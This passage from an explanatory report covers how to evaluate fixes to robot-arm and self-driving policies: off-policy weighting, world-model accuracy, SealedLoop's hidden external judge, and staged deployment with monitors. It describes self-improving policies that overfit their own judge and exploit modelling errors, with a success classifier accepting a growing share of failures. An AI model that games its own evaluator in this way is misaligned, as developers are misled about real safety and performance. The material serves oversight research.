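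However, products of many ratios vary enormously. Suppose the average squared ratio, or second moment, is 1.05 at each step, which corresponds to a modest change such as raising the probability of one of two equally likely actions from 50% to 61%. Over 200 steps, the second moment becomes 1.05²⁰⁰, or about 17,000. As a rough guide, 17,000 recorded rollouts then carry as much information as one new rollout of the edited policy. If the edit acts on only 4 of the 200 steps, the second moment is 1.05⁴, or about 1.2, and 1,000 recorded rollouts carry as much information as more than 800 new ones.

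*Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) calls this problem the "curse of horizon" and notes that it restricts the method to policies very close to the one that produced the data. In a small example from *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the recorded policy tosses a coin to decide whether to keep or replace an engine, while the new policy follows a fixed rule. After four steps, only one of 12 recorded trajectories still has a positive weight, so the whole estimate depends on that trajectory, whose weight is 16. The variance of the weight rises from 3 after two steps to 1,023 after ten.

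The method fails when the edited policy takes actions that the log lacks. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) points out that weighting cannot recover the effect of such actions from a deterministic log, and that the log must include the probabilities of the actions taken. OpenVLA, for example, always picks its highest-scoring token, so a recorded rollout gets a weight of 0 if the edit changes any of those choices and 1 otherwise. An engineer who applied the formula anyway would credit the fix with preventing every scratch in the rollouts it altered, regardless of what the arm would have done.

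She could make the original policy vary its actions slightly and record the probabilities, but this may be unsafe near a hazard. In *BranchDrive*, Khanzada, Sridhar and Kwon (2026) collected the missing actions in a simulator instead. At each of 606 decision points, they recorded what an expert driver program did, then replayed the drive 12 times, each time trying a different manoeuvre for 2.5 seconds before the expert took over again. Choosing manoeuvres with a model trained on these outcomes, rather than by a fixed preference, nearly halved the average shortfall from the best available choice. But when the researchers added a guard against getting too close to other road users, it rejected every alternative to the expert's manoeuvre because the model's predictions were too uncertain to certify any of them as safe.

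### What outcome models add

Capping the weights reduces the variance of the estimate but biases it, as *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2026) explains. Another method avoids the long product by weighting single states and actions by how often each policy visits them. *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents* (2026) notes that this method still requires data on everything the new policy might do, and that rarely recorded pairs of states and actions still get large weights.

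Doubly robust estimators combine the weights with a model that predicts outcomes. For a single decision, the estimate is

q(s, π′) + w × (y − q(s, a))

where q is the predicted harm and y the recorded harm. The prediction for the edited policy comes first, and the weighted error on the recorded action then corrects it. Suppose the model predicts a scratch rate of 3% and the weighted errors average 1 point. The estimate is 4%. An accurate model leaves little for the large weights to magnify, and accurate weights correct a poor model. If the log lacks the edited policy's actions, however, no recorded error can correct the prediction for them.

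For long tasks, a good model may not be enough either. *What is the Long-Term Value of Reliability?* (2026) reports that the variance of even doubly robust methods generally grows exponentially with the horizon unless the data include the full state. A camera-driven arm that cannot sense force, for example, does not record the full state.

A purely model-based estimate drops the weights and runs the edited policy in a simulator or a world model (a network that predicts what the robot will observe after each action). This avoids exploding weights, but the estimate is only as accurate as the model is in the states the edited policy reaches.

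### How well simulators match reality

Simulated driving scenes can look right and still be of limited use. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025) rebuilt recorded streets as three-dimensional scenes in *Model-Based Policy Adaptation for Closed-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving*. Three planners had nearly the same offline error on the rebuilt images as on the real ones. But the images are reliable only near the recorded path, so the researchers discarded simulated drives that strayed too far from it. Such a simulator is therefore least reliable when an edit sends the car somewhere new. Other traffic can be unrealistic too. In *DriveE2E*, a benchmark that Yu, Yang and colleagues (2025) built from real intersections, other vehicles follow their recorded paths and don't react to the car under test.

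In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) use real trials to correct a simulator's bias. They run some conditions both in simulation and on the robot, then add the average difference (real minus simulated) to the result of many more simulated trials. For example, if 1,000 simulated wipes give a scratch rate of 4%, and in 50 paired trials the real arm scratches three tables and the simulated arm scratches two, the corrected estimate is 6%. Its margin of error includes the uncertainty from the 50 pairs. In their experiments on robot arm policies, the method reduced the number of hardware trials needed by a modest 20% to 25%, and it gave no benefit when the simulator was too inaccurate.

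Recent world models have ranked whole policies much as real-world tests do. *RoboWorld* (2026) ran eight robot policies inside a world model and obtained a ranking close to that of a real-world leaderboard, and the agreement improved with more trials. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.983 between predicted and real success rates for six policies, each tested in 90 sessions. Its world model received each policy's whole sequence of actions in advance, so the test did not show how the policies would react to generated images. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) also found strong correlations on four physical tasks with 20 starting positions each, with slightly higher scores in the world model than in reality.

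World models vary widely in quality, and several studies have checked them only against conventional simulators. *BWM* (2026) compared six world models and reported correlations from 0.48 to 0.99 across five versions of π0.5. Some models show a task as complete after the robot has missed its grasp. *DreamTrue* (2026) reduced this fault and cut the average error in success rate from 12.9 to 7.1 points. *GroundedDream* (2026) found that two world models overestimated success most for the weakest policies, which made the differences between policies look smaller.

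Failures are the hardest part of a policy's behavior for world models to reproduce. *WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven world models and found that even the one that best tracked success rates was poor at predicting the stage at which each policy failed. When a small change to a scene, such as moving an object, lowered a policy's success rate, the world models understated the drop in 95.2% of cases. A developer who relied on them could believe that a fix works over a much wider range of conditions than it does.

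A world model can be wrong about absolute rates and still compare two policies correctly if it makes the same error on both. Ariq and Ahmad proved this, and their world model ranked 45 policies well on each of two tasks, with rank correlations of 0.96 and 0.80. It also chose better policies than fitted Q evaluation, which learns from recorded data how much reward to expect after each action. But when they trained ten policies per task further inside the fixed world model, the policies' real performance fell. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) warns that a simulator tuned on familiar policies may misrank one that visits new states or exploits a modelling error. An edited policy may do either, especially if the engineer chose the edit's strength by trying many values in the same simulator.

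### A judge that the developer cannot see

SealedLoop, a framework from November 2026, addresses the problem of tuning a policy to its own test. Huang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Keep or Roll Back?*, studied policies that improve themselves in rounds. In each round, the policy collects experience and trains on it, and a judge decides whether to keep the new version. A judge can be a person, a learned classifier or a scoring rule. Usually the same judge also selects the training data. SealedLoop adds a second judge outside the process:

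1. The evaluators fix the test conditions and scoring rule, and hide them from the improvement process.
2. The process produces a new policy using only its own judge.
3. The evaluators run the old and new policies on the same hidden conditions, one pair at a time.
4. They keep the new policy if a sequential test confirms a gain. If the test finds a loss or runs out of trials, they return to the old policy.

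The test uses the betting idea described above. After each pair it computes a range for the average gain, and it stops once the whole range lies above or below zero. If the conditions are independent draws, the chance of keeping a policy that is no better is at most 5%.

The hidden judge also makes it possible to see why a reported gain was false:

reported gain − hidden gain = (reported gain − true gain on own data) + (true gain on own data − hidden gain)

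The first bracket is the judge error, which arises when the process's own judge scores performance incorrectly on the data it is given. The second is the transfer gap, the part of a real gain on that data that does not carry over to new conditions. In one driving experiment, the reported gain exceeded the hidden gain by 0.095 on a scale from 0 to 1. Judge error accounted for 0.070 of that difference, and the transfer gap for about 0.025.

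In simulated manipulation, most of the problem came from errors by the classifier that judged from the final camera images whether the robot had put an object in a basket. In one round, it labeled 65 of 196 failures as successes, including attempts that ended with the gripper still holding the object at the basket's edge. Even so, the policies it selected were about as good as those selected by the hidden test, gaining an average of 21 points compared with 18. On new starting positions, those gains shrank to 2 and 6 points, respectively.

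In driving, a more accurate judge would not have solved the problem. Training used recordings from Las Vegas, Pittsburgh and Singapore, and the hidden test used Boston. In control runs that started from a publicly released planner, all 15 new versions scored higher on the process's own test scenes and lower in Boston. Even a judge that made no errors on those scenes would have kept 8 of the 15. None would have passed the hidden test, although it confirmed only one loss and ran out of data on the other 14. About 70% of the drop also appeared on unused recordings from the three training cities, so most of it came from new scenes rather than a new city.

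Huang and colleagues also tested the sequential rule on 76 pairs of driving policies whose Boston scores they knew from the full dataset. It accepted 11 of the 12 real gains and none of the 59 losses or the five pairs with nearly equal scores. A simpler test on a fixed sample of 50 recordings did almost as well with less than half the data. The sequential rule is worth the extra data when evaluators want to look at results along the way. When the simpler test was checked after every ten recordings, it accepted 5.9% of policies with no real gain, more than twice its nominal error rate.

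The hidden test can be too strict. In another driving experiment, where training produced real improvements, the test confirmed all 11 large gains but was inconclusive on 21 small changes, most of which were also gains. The final policy scored 0.674, up from 0.638. It would have scored 0.689 if changes had been accepted or rejected based on their true scores on the process's own scenes.

These driving results all use NAVSIM, which scores single plans on recorded scenes. Hiding the judge kept the process from fitting to it, but the scores are still offline and are not evidence about actual driving. The developer of an interpretability fix would need hidden starting conditions for whole rollouts, which a colleague could withhold while the developer chooses the feature, layer and strength.

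### Six pairs of drives in a van

Huang and colleagues tested one published improvement on a real road. ReCogDrive has one version trained by imitation and another trained further by reinforcement learning on the NAVSIM score, which raised that score from 0.861 to 0.904. The researchers installed both versions in a full-size electric van, limited to 4 metres per second, and ran them in pairs in random order. The safety driver did not know which version was in control.

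On a 144-metre route with a left curve, neither version finished any of its six drives. The imitation version drove 41.2 metres on average before the safety driver had to intervene, and the reinforced version drove 51.6 metres. The reinforced version got farther in all six pairs of drives, which would happen by chance one time in 64 if the versions were equally good. Both versions completed all three of their drives on a straight route. On a right curve, the reinforced version got farther in the only pair.

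The gain on this road was therefore in the same direction as in simulation, but its size is very uncertain. After six pairs, the sequential test put the average gain between −50% and +57% of the route. In two pairs, the difference was less than 3 metres, which the van covers in under a second at its top speed. Distance before an intervention also measures progress rather than harm, and in both versions the planned path veered towards the inner kerb. The researchers had not adapted either version to the van. A result from one vehicle on one stretch of road cannot show that the reinforced version would have fewer collisions elsewhere.

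### Releasing a fix in stages

Even a well-tested fix will meet conditions that the tests lacked, so a developer should limit how much damage an undetected fault can do. Suppose a company has 20 wiping arms, each of which cleans 30 tables a day. It could first run the edit without letting it act and record how often it would have changed a command. This takes little effort and gives the d used earlier to bound the shift in visited states. The company could then switch the edit on for two arms. They would wipe 300 tables in five days, and no scratches in that time would suggest a scratch rate below 1%, provided the wipes covered varied tables rather than the same few. Assigning jobs to the original and edited policies at random would keep the comparison fair.

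The software should also cap the edit's strength at the highest value that passed the rollout tests, because a slightly stronger edit can make a policy fail, as Jin and colleagues' tests on π0.5 showed. If a probe sets the strength, the cap also limits the effect of a bad reading.

The arm needs a fallback for when something goes wrong. If the fallback is to turn the edit off, the original policy has to continue from a state that the edited policy created, so the engineer should test it from such states. Lifting the sponge and stopping may be safer. A car has no equally simple option, because sudden braking can cause a rear-end collision. *Proactive Service Agents* cites evidence that even a monitor that predicts failures well can lower overall success, because its interventions also disrupt runs that would have succeeded. The company therefore has to test the monitor and fallback together,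 in whole rollouts.

A monitor for unfamiliar states can start from the activations recorded during the final tests. It measures how far each new activation vector lies from them and triggers the fallback when the distance is unusually large. The engineer should set the threshold based on the false-alarm rate per rollout. If the monitor raises a false alarm on 0.1% of steps, independently, about 18% of 200-step wipes will include at least one. She also has to check that the monitor catches known failures, since a dangerous state can have familiar activations.

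Retraining the policy calls for a new round of tests, because the feature or probe behind the fix may no longer mean the same thing. In SealedLoop's manipulation runs, the success classifier accepted an average of 5% of failures in the first round and 32% by the sixth, even though the researchers kept retraining the classifier. The engineer should refit the probe, repeat the sequence from recorded states to supervised rollouts, and draw fresh hidden starting conditions. Errors also add up over repeated updates. If she applies a test with a 5% error rate to 20 updates that bring no real gain, she should expect to keep up to one of them by mistake, on average.
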